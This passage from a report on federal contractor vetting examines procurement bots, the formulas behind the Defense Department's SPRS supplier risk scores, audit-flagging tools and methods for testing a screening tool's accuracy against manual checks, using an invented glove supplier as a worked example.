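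NIST's design shows why a buyer should compare a bot's steps with the manual ones before relying on it. In the manual process, staff download the exclusions record from SAM.gov as a separate step. The bot's numbered steps don't include this download. According to those steps, the user receives three SAM.gov files, but they explain how the bot makes only two. The third may well be the exclusions record, which is the most important page in the file, but an official who doesn't check could be missing it.

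### The $423,000 contract

PubKGroup's *GSA Has a New Bot to Automate Pre-Award Research* reports that Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's acting administrator, said on X that CODY "has already been used to cancel a contract." Readers could easily take this to mean that CODY found a problem with a vendor and that the vendor lost its contract as a result.

FedScoop's *GSA touts new procurement automation tool* describes the post differently, saying that completing the bot led to the cancellation of a $423,000 contract. GSA built CODY in-house, so it probably no longer needed the contract, though FedScoop doesn't say which contract it was. CODY also runs its checks before an award, when the vendor has no contract to cancel. Neither account mentions a vendor, a search result or a finding, so the episode isn't evidence that CODY's output has ever ended a contract.

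### Hours saved, and the missing measurement of accuracy

Agencies have reported or projected large time savings from these bots. In 2020 the Army said that DORA had cut the time for a check from an hour to five minutes. The IRS expected its checks, which took two to four hours, to take two minutes. Labor estimated that its bot saved 2,000 hours a year, and NIST calculated in 2021 that manual checks took more than 6,400.

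Most of these figures seem to be estimates built from assumptions. Chirico and Burchill wrote in January 2020, the month the Army deployed DORA across the service, that the bot would save each contracting professional up to 13 days a year. Their article supplies enough numbers to reconstruct something very close to this:

250,000 contract actions × 3 checks × 56 minutes saved = 700,000 hours

Divided among 7,000 staff, 700,000 hours is 100 hours each, or 12.5 working days. This assumes that every action goes through all three checks and that every manual check takes a full hour, although Chirico and Burchill write "up to an hour". By October, Route Fifty was reporting the 13 days as a saving the Army had achieved, along with $29.3 million a year in avoided costs. That is about $42 for each of the 700,000 hours, so the dollar figure is probably the same staff time priced at an hourly pay rate.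 A customer story by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives a figure of $37 million, but that covers several Army tools.

The IRS figures are also slightly inconsistent. Doing 4,300 checks a year manually, at up to four hours each, would take at most 17,200 hours a year, but Supply Chain Dive reports that the agency expected to free up "tens of thousands of hours".

NIST's numbers conflict within a single document. The 6,400 hours assume 3,200 contracts a year, at least two checks on each, and an hour per check. But the document also gives an average handling time, before automation, of five to seven minutes per item, with 18,000 to 21,000 items a year, which comes to 1,500 to 2,450 hours. Saeed puts the actual saving at 2,400 hours, based on 45 minutes per contract. If five to seven minutes per item is right, the bot would have to eliminate nearly all of the manual work to save that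 much.

The bots almost certainly save time, even if the totals are unreliable. That time matters because the IRS had lost almost 40 percent of its contracting specialists since 2010 while its workload grew. But time savings don't measure accuracy, since a bot saves as much time when it fetches the wrong company's record as when it fetches the right one.

The agency summaries also claim better accuracy. Labor's and Energy's list the same six benefits in the same words, including "improved accuracy" and "fewer administrative errors", but neither gives an error rate. Much of the wording closely follows a passage about the benefits of new technology in general in Chirico and Burchill's article. That article appeared before Labor had started its project and before Energy had chosen a product, so the phrases can't originally have described how either bot performed.

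GSA's fact sheet lists "improved data accuracy" as a benefit of CODY but gives its time savings and number of transactions as "TBD". FedScoop later reported that GSA mainly tracks the hours CODY saves. The IRS has a count of 53,000 errors found, but it comes from a different tool, which looks for missing or outdated contract clauses. The Federal Acquisition Institute is more careful in its overview of these bots, *Contractor Responsibility*, which lists less staff time, faster processing, better compliance and audit readiness as benefits, but not accuracy.

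It is reasonable to think that bots copy information more accurately than people do. People mistype numbers and forget to save pages, especially from July to September, when NIST's purchasing peaks. A working bot repeats the same steps every time. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of bot and manual checks on the same vendors, which would be needed to support the claim. Even if bots do make fewer copying errors, they can fail in other ways.

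### How a fetched record goes wrong

The simplest failure is a wrong identifier. Labor's first prototype took DUNS numbers from a spreadsheet attached to an email, and mistyped numbers caused errors. The department switched to web forms that could check what people entered. NIST's design emails the user if a number is bad. These safeguards catch a mistyped number only if it belongs to no company. If it belongs to another company, the bot returns a complete report on the wrong firm. The only clue to the mistake is the name and address in the report, so a person has to compare them with the offer.

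A search on the correct identifier can still miss problems at a parent or sister company, because the identifier belongs to one legal entity. Under the codified FAR, officers normally treat affiliates as separate firms, but they must consider an affiliate's record when it may reflect badly on the bidder. NIST's design handles this better than most because its bot opens and saves the FAPIIS page on corporate relationships, though that helps only if somebody has filled the page in. *Federal Awardee Database Integration Falls Short*, written by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight soon after FAPIIS records moved to SAM.gov, reports that searches for owners and predecessors returned nothing and that companies did not have to supply this information. A screenshot of a blank entry therefore looks the same whether the firm has no parent or never named one.

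Other records can be missing too. The watchdog downloaded a data file with a little over 3,000 integrity reports, but its search of the website at about the same time returned around 2,500. It could not find any civil, criminal or administrative proceedings on the site, including ones it expected for the defense contractors Lockheed Martin and Leidos, so a bot that copied those pages perfectly would have reported none. It also noted a 14-day delay before new records appeared.

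The watchdog searched as a member of the public, which may explain part of the gap. Some records are visible only to federal users with the right permissions, according to the Department of Energy's notice about the move, so a bot's results can depend on which account it uses. Route Fifty described DORA in 2020 as drawing on two public websites. An officer at any agency would do well to ask whether its bot searches the public view or the official one.

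The websites that bots use also change. NIST's design had the bot open the FAPIIS website, enter a DUNS number and click through the results. In April 2022 the government replaced the DUNS number with a new identifier, and in December it moved the FAPIIS records and began requiring users to sign in to see them. NIST would have had to rebuild all of those steps within about 16 months of writing them down. On February 24 this year, GSA shut the search page of FPDS.gov, one of the sources that Hagan lists for CODY, as GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) announced. Labor's summary warns that bots are not "one and done" and need maintenance.

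A web page can change without producing an error. The old FAPIIS address, for example, now loads a notice that the records have moved. A bot that checks only whether the page has loaded would record a success, take a screenshot of the notice, and find no adverse records on it.

A failed search can look like a clean result, which is probably the most dangerous failure because nothing seems wrong. NIST's design addresses part of the problem. If a website is down, the developer receives an email with a screenshot, and the results sent to the user are marked as a success or failure. When an unforeseen error occurs, the bot logs it and continues the check. This is risky unless the person who signs sees the log as well as the documents that did arrive. The design also includes a table for listing unusual cases in the business process and how the bot should handle each one, but the table is empty.

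A bot needs to distinguish at least three outcomes for every search: it found a record, it completed the search and found nothing, or it did not complete the search. A form with a single box for "adverse information found" does not distinguish the last two.

A check can still fail when the bot works correctly, because the bot can fetch a record of a civil settlement, flag it and attach the page, but can't tell whether the settlement bears on this contract. A dispute over unpaid overtime at one warehouse and a fraud case over faked safety tests may fall into the same category in the database. According to the flowchart in the Federal Acquisition Institute's *Activity 22*, an officer who finds relevant criminal, civil or administrative proceedings should ask for more information and record in the contract file how he or she took the FAPIIS information into account. A signed flag doesn't meet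 the second requirement, because it shows only that the officer had the information.

### Checking an invented glove supplier

Suppose an invented firm, Calder Ridge Medical, has made the best offer for the hospitals' 100,000 boxes of gloves. A contract specialist sends the firm's identifier to the agency's bot, which returns screenshots and a memo with no flags four minutes later. The specialist reviews the memo line by line.

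| Item | What the bot returned | What the specialist sees | Entry in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A name and address | Both match the offer | Confirmed |
| Exclusions | No match | The screenshot shows a finished search for the right identifier, with today's date | Searched, nothing found |
| Integrity records | Blank | The screenshot shows a sign-in page | Search not completed |
| Parent company | Blank | The offer mentions an owner, Calder Ridge Holdings | Not yet searched |
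| Performance reviews | Not covered | The bot does not search CPARS | Not yet searched |
| Finances and capacity | Not covered | The databases hold little on either | Evidence needed |

Only the exclusions result is a true negative. The integrity line is blank, as it would be for a firm with a clean record, but the bot never got past the sign-in page.

The specialist signs in and repeats the integrity search by hand. The search returns one record, which shows that another agency terminated Calder Ridge's surgical gown contract for default fourteen months ago because deliveries were late. A search on the parent company finds nothing. CPARS holds three performance reviews, two satisfactory and one poor. The poor review covers the same gown contract, so it adds detail about the termination but isn't a second failure.

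The contracting officer asks the firm to explain. Calder Ridge replies that a flood closed its only factory, and sends the insurer's report and a contract it has since signed with a second manufacturer. The officer phones the official who terminated the gown contract. That official confirms the flood but adds that the firm waited three weeks to tell him. The firm's bank confirms its credit, and the second manufacturer confirms that it has capacity for the glove order.

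The officer finds Calder Ridge responsible and writes in the file that the cause of the default was outside the firm's control, that a second source now reduces the risk, and that the slow warning is a reason to ask for weekly delivery reports. Another officer might want to see the second factory's delivery record before deciding. Either officer would be judging the actual record, which the original memo would not have allowed.

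If the website had stayed down all day, the officer could not have treated the blank as a pass. In *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, a report for Congress, Manuel (2014) quotes the rule that no award can be made unless the officer "makes an affirmative determination of responsibility." A search that never ran can't support that determination. The blank isn't evidence against Calder Ridge either, so it would be unfair to reject the firm for lack of a "clear indication" of responsibility because the agency's bot could not sign in. The officer should look for the same records in CPARS or wait until the website is back.

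The specialist should also tell the bot's owner about the sign-in page. The bot has probably left the same blank in every memo since the page changed, and some of the vendors in those memos already have contracts.

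## Using supplier risk scores and red flags

When a bot finds Calder Ridge's terminated contract, the officer still decides how much it matters. Whoever designs a risk score makes much of that decision in advance by choosing how many points to deduct for a termination and how quickly the penalty fades. The Defense Department scores its suppliers this way in a web application called the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS). The department publishes the arithmetic in the *SPRS Evaluation Criteria Manual* (2024), so anyone can work out how a late delivery affects a supplier's score.

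### Ratings for the item, the price and the supplier

SPRS produces separate ratings for the item, the price and the supplier. The item rating is either "High Risk" or "Not High Risk". An item can be high risk because, for example, its manufacturers are leaving the market or counterfeiters often copy it. The Defense Logistics Agency has classed a whole group of electronic components as high risk because of counterfeiting. SPRS also uses predictive analytics to find items that are likely to be counterfeit, but the manual gives no formula for this.

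The price rating compares a bid with what the government has paid for the same item since January 2010, adjusted for inflation. After removing outliers, the software calculates the average price and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the prices vary. It rates a bid "within range" if the price is within two standard deviations of the average, and "high" or "low" otherwise.

This works poorly with a short price history. If the department has bought a glove twice, at inflation-adjusted prices of $10.00 and $10.20 a box, the average is $10.10 and the standard deviation is 10 cents. The expected range is $9.90 to $10.30, so a bid of $10.50 counts as high although it is only 3 percent above the higher of the two earlier prices. SPRS assigns a "low" confidence score to any average based on fewer than three prices, but an officer who reads only the word "high" will miss it. The rating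 also can't show whether the old prices were fair. If the government has overpaid for years, another overpriced bid will be within range.

The supplier rating combines ten factors, such as delivery, quality and CPARS reviews, for each company identifier. It uses records from the last three years, and the software recalculates it every day. Most records lose influence steadily as they age:

weight = (1,095 − age in days) ÷ 1,095

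A record from today counts in full, one from eighteen months ago counts about half, and after three years it counts for nothing.

### How one late delivery moves the score

The delivery factor is a score out of 100:

delivery score = 0.6 × on-time score + 0.4 × days-late score

The on-time score is the percentage of deliveries that arrived on time, and the days-late score is 100 minus the average number of days late, with a minimum of zero. Both use the age weights, which cancel out if all the records are the same age. Suppose they are, and a supplier delivers one order 30 days late and all its others on time.

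| Deliveries on record | On-time score | Days-late score | Delivery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the late one) | 0 | 70 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 85 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 80 | 94 | 85.6 |
| 20 | 95 | 98.5 | 96.4 |

One late delivery leaves a supplier with no other deliveries on record at 28 points and a supplier with a longer record at 96. Both scores describe the suppliers' records correctly, but the 28 is a much weaker guide to the future because one delivery isn't enough to tell whether the firm is always late or had one bad month.

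Most of the penalty is for being late at all. In the five-delivery case, a supplier loses 12 points for lateness and only 0.08 more for each day, so it loses 12.08 points for being one day late and 14.4 for being 30 days late. The age weights can increase the penalty for a firm that sells to the department only occasionally. If the four good deliveries were due two years ago, and the late one was due last month and arrived today, the score falls from 85.6 to 69.6.

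During the rulemaking for SPRS, a commenter objected that the Department of Defense's payment system was never designed to measure on-time delivery. The department replied in the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023) that SPRS uses records from that system only if it can match a required delivery date to an actual one. That helps with missing data, but correctly matched dates can still make a supplier look late if the government caused the delay and nobody changed the due date.

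### Calder Ridge's full score

Suppose that Calder Ridge has two Defense Department contracts, one for gloves and one for gowns, and that the department terminated the gown contract for default 438 days ago. A record that old has a weight of exactly 0.6. Nine glove deliveries arrived on time, and all ten delivery records are about the same age.

| Factor | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected counterfeits | Starts at 100; no reports | 100.0 |
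| Quality | Ranks in the middle third of its competitors | 50.0 |
| Delivery | Nine on time; the terminated order counts as 180 days late | 86.8 |
| CPARS reviews | (0.8 + 0.4 − 3.0) ÷ 2 | −0.9 |
| Corrective action requests | Starts at 60; none | 60.0 |
| Other product alerts | Starts at 10; none | 10.0 |
| Integrity records | 50 − (25 × 0.6 ÷ 2) | 42.5 |
| Corrective action plans, surveys and program assessments (three factors) | No records | 0.0 |
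| **Total** | | **348.4** |

Each CPARS review is worth between +10 for "exceptional" and −10 for "unsatisfactory". Calder Ridge has two satisfactory reviews, worth +1 each, and a marginal one for the gowns, worth −5. The table shows these values after weighting for age. The divisor of 2 is a "scaling factor", calculated by counting the product categories on each of the firm's contracts and adding the counts together. It keeps large suppliers from losing points simply because more contracts produce more records.

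If the gown contract had gone well and earned a satisfactory review, the total would have been 370.9. The failure therefore lowered the total by 22.5 points, of which 13.2 came from delivery, 7.5 from integrity records and 1.8 from reviews. The specialist who checked Calder Ridge by hand recognised the poor review and the termination as one event, but this formula counts that event in three places. The department may well want a default to lower the total that much, but the formula has no input for the flood or the second factory.

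The choice of weights can affect a supplier's score more than anything the supplier does. According to SPRS's *Updates to Quality and Supplier Score Transcript*, the quality factor used to weight every product category equally, and it now gives more weight to categories where the supplier has more records. In the manual's example, a supplier has 200 records in one category, where it ranks in the top third, and one record in each of two others. Its quality factor would be 60 under the old method and is about 90 under the new one. The supplier gains about 30 points without changing its work, which is more than the whole penalty for Calder Ridge's default. The manual's calculation contains two small errors that barely affect the result, and they are easy to find because the department publishes the formula.

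### Colours, and firms with few records

SPRS ranks suppliers by score and assigns each a colour based on its rank. The top 5 percent are blue, the next 10 percent purple, the next 70 percent green, the next 10 percent yellow and the bottom 5 percent red. Some suppliers are therefore always red, however good they all are, and a supplier near a boundary can change colour because other suppliers' scores moved. The defence rules define supplier risk as a "probability", but the manual gives no failure rate for any colour, so an officer cannot tell from a red rating how likely the supplier is to fail.

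Officers also need to note which report they used. According to SPRS's *Supplier Risk* page, the stand-alone supplier report does not reflect whether a vendor is on the Defense Logistics Agency's list of qualified manufacturers, so another SPRS report may show a different result for the same firm.

A firm with contracts but no scored records gets a green rating with an asterisk instead of a number. A firm with neither gets black, which means "no score", and an excluded firm gets grey. Under *Subpart 204.76* of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the Defense Department's own rules to the FAR, officers may not consider a firm without a rating favourably or unfavourably. This resembles the Part 9 protection for firms with no performance history.

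A firm loses this protection as soon as it has a rating, even if the rating is based on almost no data. For example, a consultancy with one satisfactory CPARS review and no delivery or quality records would start with 220 points because it has no counterfeit reports, corrective action requests, alerts or integrity records. The review would add at most one point. The consultancy would get nothing for delivery or quality, where Calder Ridge gets 136.8 points. It would therefore score about 221 with nothing bad on its record, well below the 348 that Calder Ridge scores after a default.

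The manual describes a score without delivery data as "not affected", but the missing data does affect the supplier's ranking. If the software follows the manual exactly, the consultancy might have been better off with no review. It can't easily find out, because suppliers can see only their own ratings, according to DFARS's *Notice on the Use of the Supplier Performance Risk System* (2023). An officer should therefore look at the ten factors before treating a low colour rating as a warning.

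The department did not expect the 2023 rule to affect small firms materially. It awarded an average of about 338,000 contracts a year to some 22,760 small businesses, or roughly 15 each, though many of those firms could have received only one or two.

### What officers must do with the ratings

Under the codified DFARS, the contracting officer "shall consider" price risk and supplier risk, if SPRS has them, as part of the award decision. For products with a recognised item number, the officer must also consider item risk. The Department of Defense explained in 2023 that the ratings are not a mandatory, stand-alone evaluation factor, and that officers weigh them within broader factors. An officer can therefore choose a yellow-rated supplier over a blue-rated one for good reasons. The DFARS also forbids officers to rely solely on the price rating when they decide that a price is fair and reasonable.

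Under *PGI 204.76*, the department's guidance from before the current rewrite, a bad rating is mostly a reason for care. If SPRS shows a price risk, the officer does more price analysis. If it shows a supplier risk, the officer adjusts oversight of the contract, for example by requiring tests on the first items produced. The officer also has to record in the contract file any action taken because of SPRS. An officer who checks a rating and sensibly does nothing would be wise to record that too, because otherwise the file won't show that anyone checked.

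The rewritten defence rules still tell contracting officers to consider a supplier's SPRS rating when determining responsibility. The instruction is in the Department of War (formerly Defense Department) document *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*, which took effect on February 17, 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, describes this as a change from relying on CPARS records, but the 2023 rule already required officers to consider the rating. The rewrite did remove references to CPARS and termination records from the same paragraph of the rule. SPRS is now the only source of performance information named there, which may lead officers to rely on it more.

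The price rating depends on Part 204 of the rules, which the Department of War replaced through a separate deviation dated February 3, 2026, according to its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*. The new Part 9 deviation still refers officers to the old SPRS section in Part 204, which suggests that the section remains in force. For the exact duty on price, officers and bidders should rely on the Part 204 deviation, not the codified text.

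### The Air Force's missing price analysis

In March 2025, GAO ruled for the first time on what happens when an agency skips this step. The Air Force's request for proposals to provide communications support for an air operations centre had included the SPRS provision. Two bidders, MicroTechnologies and SMS Data Products Group, protested. According to the law firm Bradley, the record showed that the Air Force had done a limited supplier risk analysis and no price risk analysis in SPRS.

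The Air Force argued that SPRS didn't have the data for a price analysis. It added that the provision lets officers consider "other available and relevant information", and that it had done so by using the FAR's ordinary price analysis methods.

GAO sustained both protests, ruling for the bidders on fairly narrow grounds. It found that the Air Force's own price analysis was unreasonable and so could not satisfy the SPRS requirement, even if a substitute was allowed. It did not decide whether an agency may replace the SPRS analysis with its own, or whether SPRS had the price data.

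The decisions therefore show that an agency that skips a required rating has to defend whatever it did instead, though they don't establish that skipping it is always enough to lose a protest. An officer who relies solely on the price rating also breaks the rules. If SPRS has no price data for an item, the officer can quickly save the search result that shows this. Such a record would have settled one of the questions GAO left open.

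### Tools that flag cases for investigators

Contracting officers use risk scores to assess one firm before an award, while audit offices use them to choose which of thousands of tenders and payments to examine. A wrong flag does less harm if it only leads an auditor to read a file, though it still takes the auditor's time and may delay a sound supplier's contract.

Brazil's Alice has the most impressive reported results. The OECD reports that it cut average audit times from 400 days to eight and led to the cancellation of contracts worth billions. Audits may be faster because software does the searching, or because reviewing a tender notice is a smaller job than the audits used for comparison. The value of the cancelled contracts could also overstate the savings, since the government may still have to buy the goods. Most importantly, the OECD doesn't report what share of Alice's flags proved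 correct when investigated. When real problems are rare, even a fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms.

The European Commission offers a tool called Arachne to the national authorities that manage EU funds. It calculates risk indicators by combining data on projects and contracts with commercial information about companies and their owners. A person is supposed to check each alert, since an alert isn't proof of fraud. Like Alice, Arachne should be judged on how many of its alerts investigators confirm and how many bad projects it misses, which can't be worked out from the number of alerts.

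A newer method examines payments made after the contract has been awarded. Christodoulides (2026), in *The payment heterogeneity index*, analysed six months of payments by the City of York Council in England, worth about £169 million. The index measures how unusual a supplier's pattern of payment amounts is. It fits up to four bell curves to the amounts, so a firm that usually bills either £300 or £9,000 shows up as having two groups. It then combines the number of groups with measures of how lopsided the amounts are, how extreme the largest are, and how far apart the groups are.

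The index picked out about 12 suppliers for review. Christodoulides doesn't claim they did anything wrong, and points out that fixed fees, regular billing schedules or the council's habit of batching payments could produce the same patterns. Human reviewers found the selected cases plausible, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed error or fraud.

Few suppliers can get a score. The method needs at least 50 payments to fit even two curves, and only 119 of the council's 1,896 suppliers (6 percent) had that many. Those 119 accounted for about 70 percent of the payments. Christodoulides stresses that the excluded firms are not lower risk and recommends simple rules or manual review for them.

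The index also depends on matching names correctly because, as Christodoulides acknowledges, a wrong merge directly changes a supplier's apparent pattern. The software merged similar names before scoring, and the published list of successful merges includes York City Football Club and the York City Football Club Foundation. A club and its foundation are usually separate organisations, and combining their payments could create two distinct groups of amounts, which is the sort of pattern the index is designed to find.

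### How selective data mislead

A supplier's score can be unfair even when the formula is correct and the records are accurate, because officials don't inspect every supplier equally closely. For the corrective action factor in SPRS, for example, every supplier starts with 60 points and can only lose them. Government inspectors issue a corrective action request when they find that a supplier has broken a contract requirement, so a firm that no inspector ever visits keeps all 60 points.

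Suppose inspectors visit one factory ten times and another once, and each visit has a 20 percent chance of leading to a request that takes ten points off the firm's score. Before the adjustments for age and number of contracts, the first firm would lose 20 points on average and the second 2, even though they are equally careful. Inspectors may have had good reason to visit the first factory more often, in which case part of the gap reflects a real difference between the firms, but nobody can tell from the score how much.

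More inspection can raise a score. In the quality factor, a delivery that passes a Navy inspection earns between 1.1 and 1.4 points before adjustments, while an uneventful delivery with no quality record earns 0.1. A good firm selling to the Navy therefore has chances to raise its score that an equally good firm selling to the Army lacks.

Scores can also affect the data that produce later scores. If officers follow *PGI 204.76* and increase oversight of a low-rated supplier, inspectors will probably find more faults there, and the rating may fall further. The extra oversight may still be sensible. To tell whether the supplier is getting worse, the agency has to compare faults per inspection rather than total faults.

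The problem is more serious when a statistical model is trained on past investigations. Two groups of 100 suppliers might each include ten dishonest firms. Suppose investigators check 50 randomly chosen firms in the first group and ten in the second, and catch five dishonest firms in the first and one in the second. If the training data label every other firm as honest, the rate of dishonesty appears to be 5 percent in the first group and 1 percent in the second. A model trained on these labels will rate the first group as five times as risky. Investigators who follow its ratings will return to that group and find more cases that seem to confirm the model.

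If the agency counts only the firms it checked, the error disappears. Investigators caught five of the 50 firms they checked in the first group and one of the ten in the second, or 10 percent of each. The data therefore need separate labels for firms that investigators found dishonest, firms they checked and cleared, and firms they never checked. A past flag shouldn't count as a finding of dishonesty, because an investigator may have dismissed it.

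This correction works in the example because the investigators chose firms at random. Real investigators mostly follow tips and earlier flags, so the firms they check aren't typical of the rest. An agency can reduce the bias by reserving some checks for randomly chosen suppliers, including new and small ones that no tool has flagged. Most of these checks will find nothing, which makes them hard to justify when staff are busy, but without them the agency has no good way to learn which problems its flags miss.

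## Testing a screening tool against manual checks

Once a screening tool is in use, an agency can find out what the tool misses by randomly checking vendors it did not flag. The agency can learn much of this beforehand by having the tool and staff screen the same vendors and comparing the results. The most common mistake is to assume the manual results are correct.

### Setting up a fair comparison

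Suppose the hospital agency wants to test its bot. It picks 300 vendors at random from recent purchases and adds 100 whose records contain known problems, such as an exclusion under a former name or a contract terminated for default. Two contract specialists check all 400 by hand on the day the bot runs, because the databases change overnight. Neither specialist sees the other's results or the bot's. They record unfinished searches separately from searches that found no problems.

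A third reviewer settles each disagreement by opening the source records, preferably without knowing which result came from the bot. The reviewer also has to check cases where the two specialists agree and only the bot differs, since the bot may have found a record they both missed. Checking a few cases where all three agree is also worthwhile, because a blank page about parent companies can mislead all of them.

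The agency then scores the bot and an ordinary single manual check against the settled answers. If it scored the bot against one specialist instead, every record the specialist overlooked would count as the bot's error.

Two independent checks also let the agency make a rough estimate of how many problem records people miss. Suppose one specialist finds 40, the other finds 36, and 32 appear on both lists, so together they have found 44. The second specialist found 32 of the first one's 40, or 80 percent. If that rate holds for all the problem records, there are about 36 ÷ 0.8 = 45, one more than the two specialists found together. A single check would have missed five or nine. The real total is probably higher, because both people tend to miss the same obscure records. The planted cases help here because the agency knows how many there are.

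One audit suggests that official records kept by people can be quite inaccurate. ACT-IAC's *Emerging Technologies and Acquisition* (2021), a paper from a joint government and industry group, reports that the inspector general for the IRS examined 57 fields of the agency's spending data for fiscal year 2019 and found inaccuracy rates of 5 to 52 percent. These figures describe spending data rather than vendor checks, so they can't be used as the specialists' error rate, but they are a good reason to measure it.

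A single error count isn't much use, because it treats a misspelled address the same as a missed exclusion. The agency should separately count matches to the wrong firm, missed records, outdated records and unfinished searches reported as clean, and estimate how much harm each kind does. It should also score the bot only on the work the bot does. A bot that fetches records can get every record right even if the officer later makes a poor decision.

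### When one vendor in a hundred is unsound

A fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. This would happen, for example, if 1 percent of 10,000 vendors were unsound and the tool caught 95 percent of the unsound vendors and cleared 95 percent of the sound ones.

| Illustrative figures | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound vendors | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound vendors | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
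| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16 percent, are right. Sound vendors are so numerous that the 5 percent wrongly flagged far outnumber all the unsound ones. The tool's overall accuracy is 95 percent, but an agency would get 99 percent by clearing every vendor. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad way to choose a tool for finding rare problems.

Whether 495 false flags are too many depends on the cost of checking flagged vendors and the cost of missing unsound ones. If an officer can resolve each flag in half an hour, at $60 an hour, the 590 flags cost $17,700. If the five missed vendors all win contracts and fail, at $50,000 each, the misses cost $250,000. On these numbers the agency should accept more false flags. A more sensitive setting that caught 98 unsound vendors but cleared only 90 percent of the sound ones would add about $15,000 of checking and save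 $150,000. But this holds only if officers resolve the flags. If they pass over flagged firms instead, the new setting would deny 990 sound suppliers a fair chance.

Planted cases make unsound vendors more common in the test than in ordinary work, which raises the share of flags that are correct. If half the vendors in a test were unsound, about 95 percent of the same tool's flags would be correct. The agency should therefore measure how often the tool catches unsound vendors and how often it clears sound ones, then apply both rates to the share of unsound vendors it expects in ordinary work.

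### Three hundred checks without an error

Suppose the bot makes no errors on the 300 randomly chosen vendors. Its true error rate could still be close to 1 percent. If the true rate is p and the checks are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a tool's true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 manual checks would be about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 300 checks without an error therefore rule out error rates above roughly 1 percent, but not lower ones. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of checks, so after 100 checks without an error, the rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

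The 300 random vendors provide very little evidence about missed problems. If 1 percent are unsound, the sample contains about three unsound vendors, and a tool that misses half of all unsound vendors would still catch all three one time in eight. The 100 planted cases are a better test of misses. If the bot catches them all, its miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as 3 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 300 such cases with no misses.

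A bot's errors are probably not independent, because one change to a website can cause errors in every search of that site. Three hundred checks run in one afternoon test the bot only on the websites as they were that afternoon, so it is better to spread the checks over several weeks.

### The error rates that agencies have not published

No agency appears to have published an error rate for a responsibility bot. The Regulatory Review calls for more layers of review to guard against determinations based on bad data, but an agency can't tell how much review it needs without knowing how often the bot is wrong.

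Published tests of software that checks bid documents are also hard to find. An IRS pilot came fairly close, although it dealt with signed contracts. According to ACT-IAC, one company's software checked whether the signing date in each award document matched the date in the federal contracts database. Another company's bot corrected database entries in under a quarter of a second each, while a person needed about three minutes. The IRS carried out full quality checks of the results, so someone presumably knew how often the software was wrong, but ACT-IAC reports the return on investment rather than the error rate. The batches were also small, so even if all 76 of the pilot's COVID-19 corrections were right, the true error rate could have been almost 4 percent.

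Tools for investigators have more published figures, but these don't compare the tools with manual work. The OECD cites research that detected collusion in auctions with 81 to 95 percent accuracy. It also reports that Brazil's Alice tool analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and prompted 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases.

### Homeland Security's past-performance project

The Department of Homeland Security's project to find relevant CPARS reviews had many of the elements of a proper test, but it began without a measured baseline. The draft solicitation, quoted in FedScoop's *Can AI predict if a contractor will deliver?*, relied on "anecdotal evidence" that officers struggled with the volume of records. Polly Hall, of the department's Procurement Innovation Lab, gave a plausible account of the problem in FedScoop's *DHS tests AI for making sense of contractor past-performance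 data*. Even after filtering, a search often left hundreds of reviews, which officers had to open one PDF at a time, and she said a human reader might miss something very relevant.

In 2019 the department gave nine companies $50,000 each to build prototypes in four months. According to ACT-IAC, the test data consisted of about 1,000 records on about eight contractors, along with one sample solicitation. That is around 125 records per contractor, compared with an average of roughly 17 across CPARS. It makes sense to test such a tool on contractors with long histories, because officers need the most help with them, but the results may not apply to a small firm with three reviews.

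People had rated the records so that the companies could train their software on them. A fair test would therefore have needed rated records that the companies had never seen. FedScoop reports that all the companies agreed the next phase needed more data.

Seven of the nine companies produced working prototypes. Simpson writes in *The Birth and Testing of a New AI Tool for Market Research* that four later had software that could "accurately identify" the most relevant reviews. He worked at the lab and knew the project well, but his article gives no error rate and does not compare the software with officers doing the same search. The department had reserved the right to bring in academic researchers to assess the prototypes' validity and reliability. *Improving effectiveness of procurement processes*, from CAOE, a research centre at Arizona State University, sets out a plan to study how buyers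 should use performance reviews, including the issues that machine learning raises.

In 2022, after three of the companies had adapted their software for market research, the department surveyed the 140 staff in the pilot to collect a baseline. Of the 52 who replied, more than 90 percent rated the quality of manual market research as satisfactory or good, with room for improvement. The survey also asked how long the work took. But it recorded people's opinions of their own work, and nobody counted the capable vendors they had overlooked. Repeating the survey after the pilot, as the department planned, would show whether staff liked the tools and felt they worked faster.

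A direct test would not be very expensive. For each of 20 past solicitations, two officers could separately mark which of the bidders' reviews are relevant, and a third could settle any disagreements. The agency would then count how many of the relevant reviews appear in the tool's first ten results, and how many another officer finds in an hour of ordinary searching.

The department also hoped to explore whether software can predict that a vendor will deliver, which would be much harder to test. The obvious outcome to predict is the vendor's next CPARS rating. But Devex's *USAID enlists artificial intelligence to fix contractor evaluations* reports that contracting experts and government watchdogs say the system's flaws lead to arbitrary scores. One person Devex interviewed described a tendency to give everyone a middling rating. Software that predicted "satisfactory" for every vendor might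 match most officers' ratings and still be useless.

### Name matching under test

The best measurements come from banks' sanctions screening. Software compares each name with a list, and someone decides whether a near match is the same person or company. An exclusions check is similar when the buyer has only a name, as often happens with a firm's owners or directors.

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested eight language models at the US Federal Reserve Board. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with four alternatives, making 2,756 comparisons per model: an identical copy, a plausible variant, a misleading near match and something unrelated. On average, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best conventional matching software and found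 11 percent more true matches.

The second figure depends heavily on what the models were compared with. On raw text, their advantage in finding true matches was 40 percent. It fell to about 17 percent once Allen and Hatfield standardised abbreviations such as "Ltd", and to 11 percent against a better matching formula. An agency that compares a new tool with a neglected old one may pay for an improvement it could get by tidying its data.

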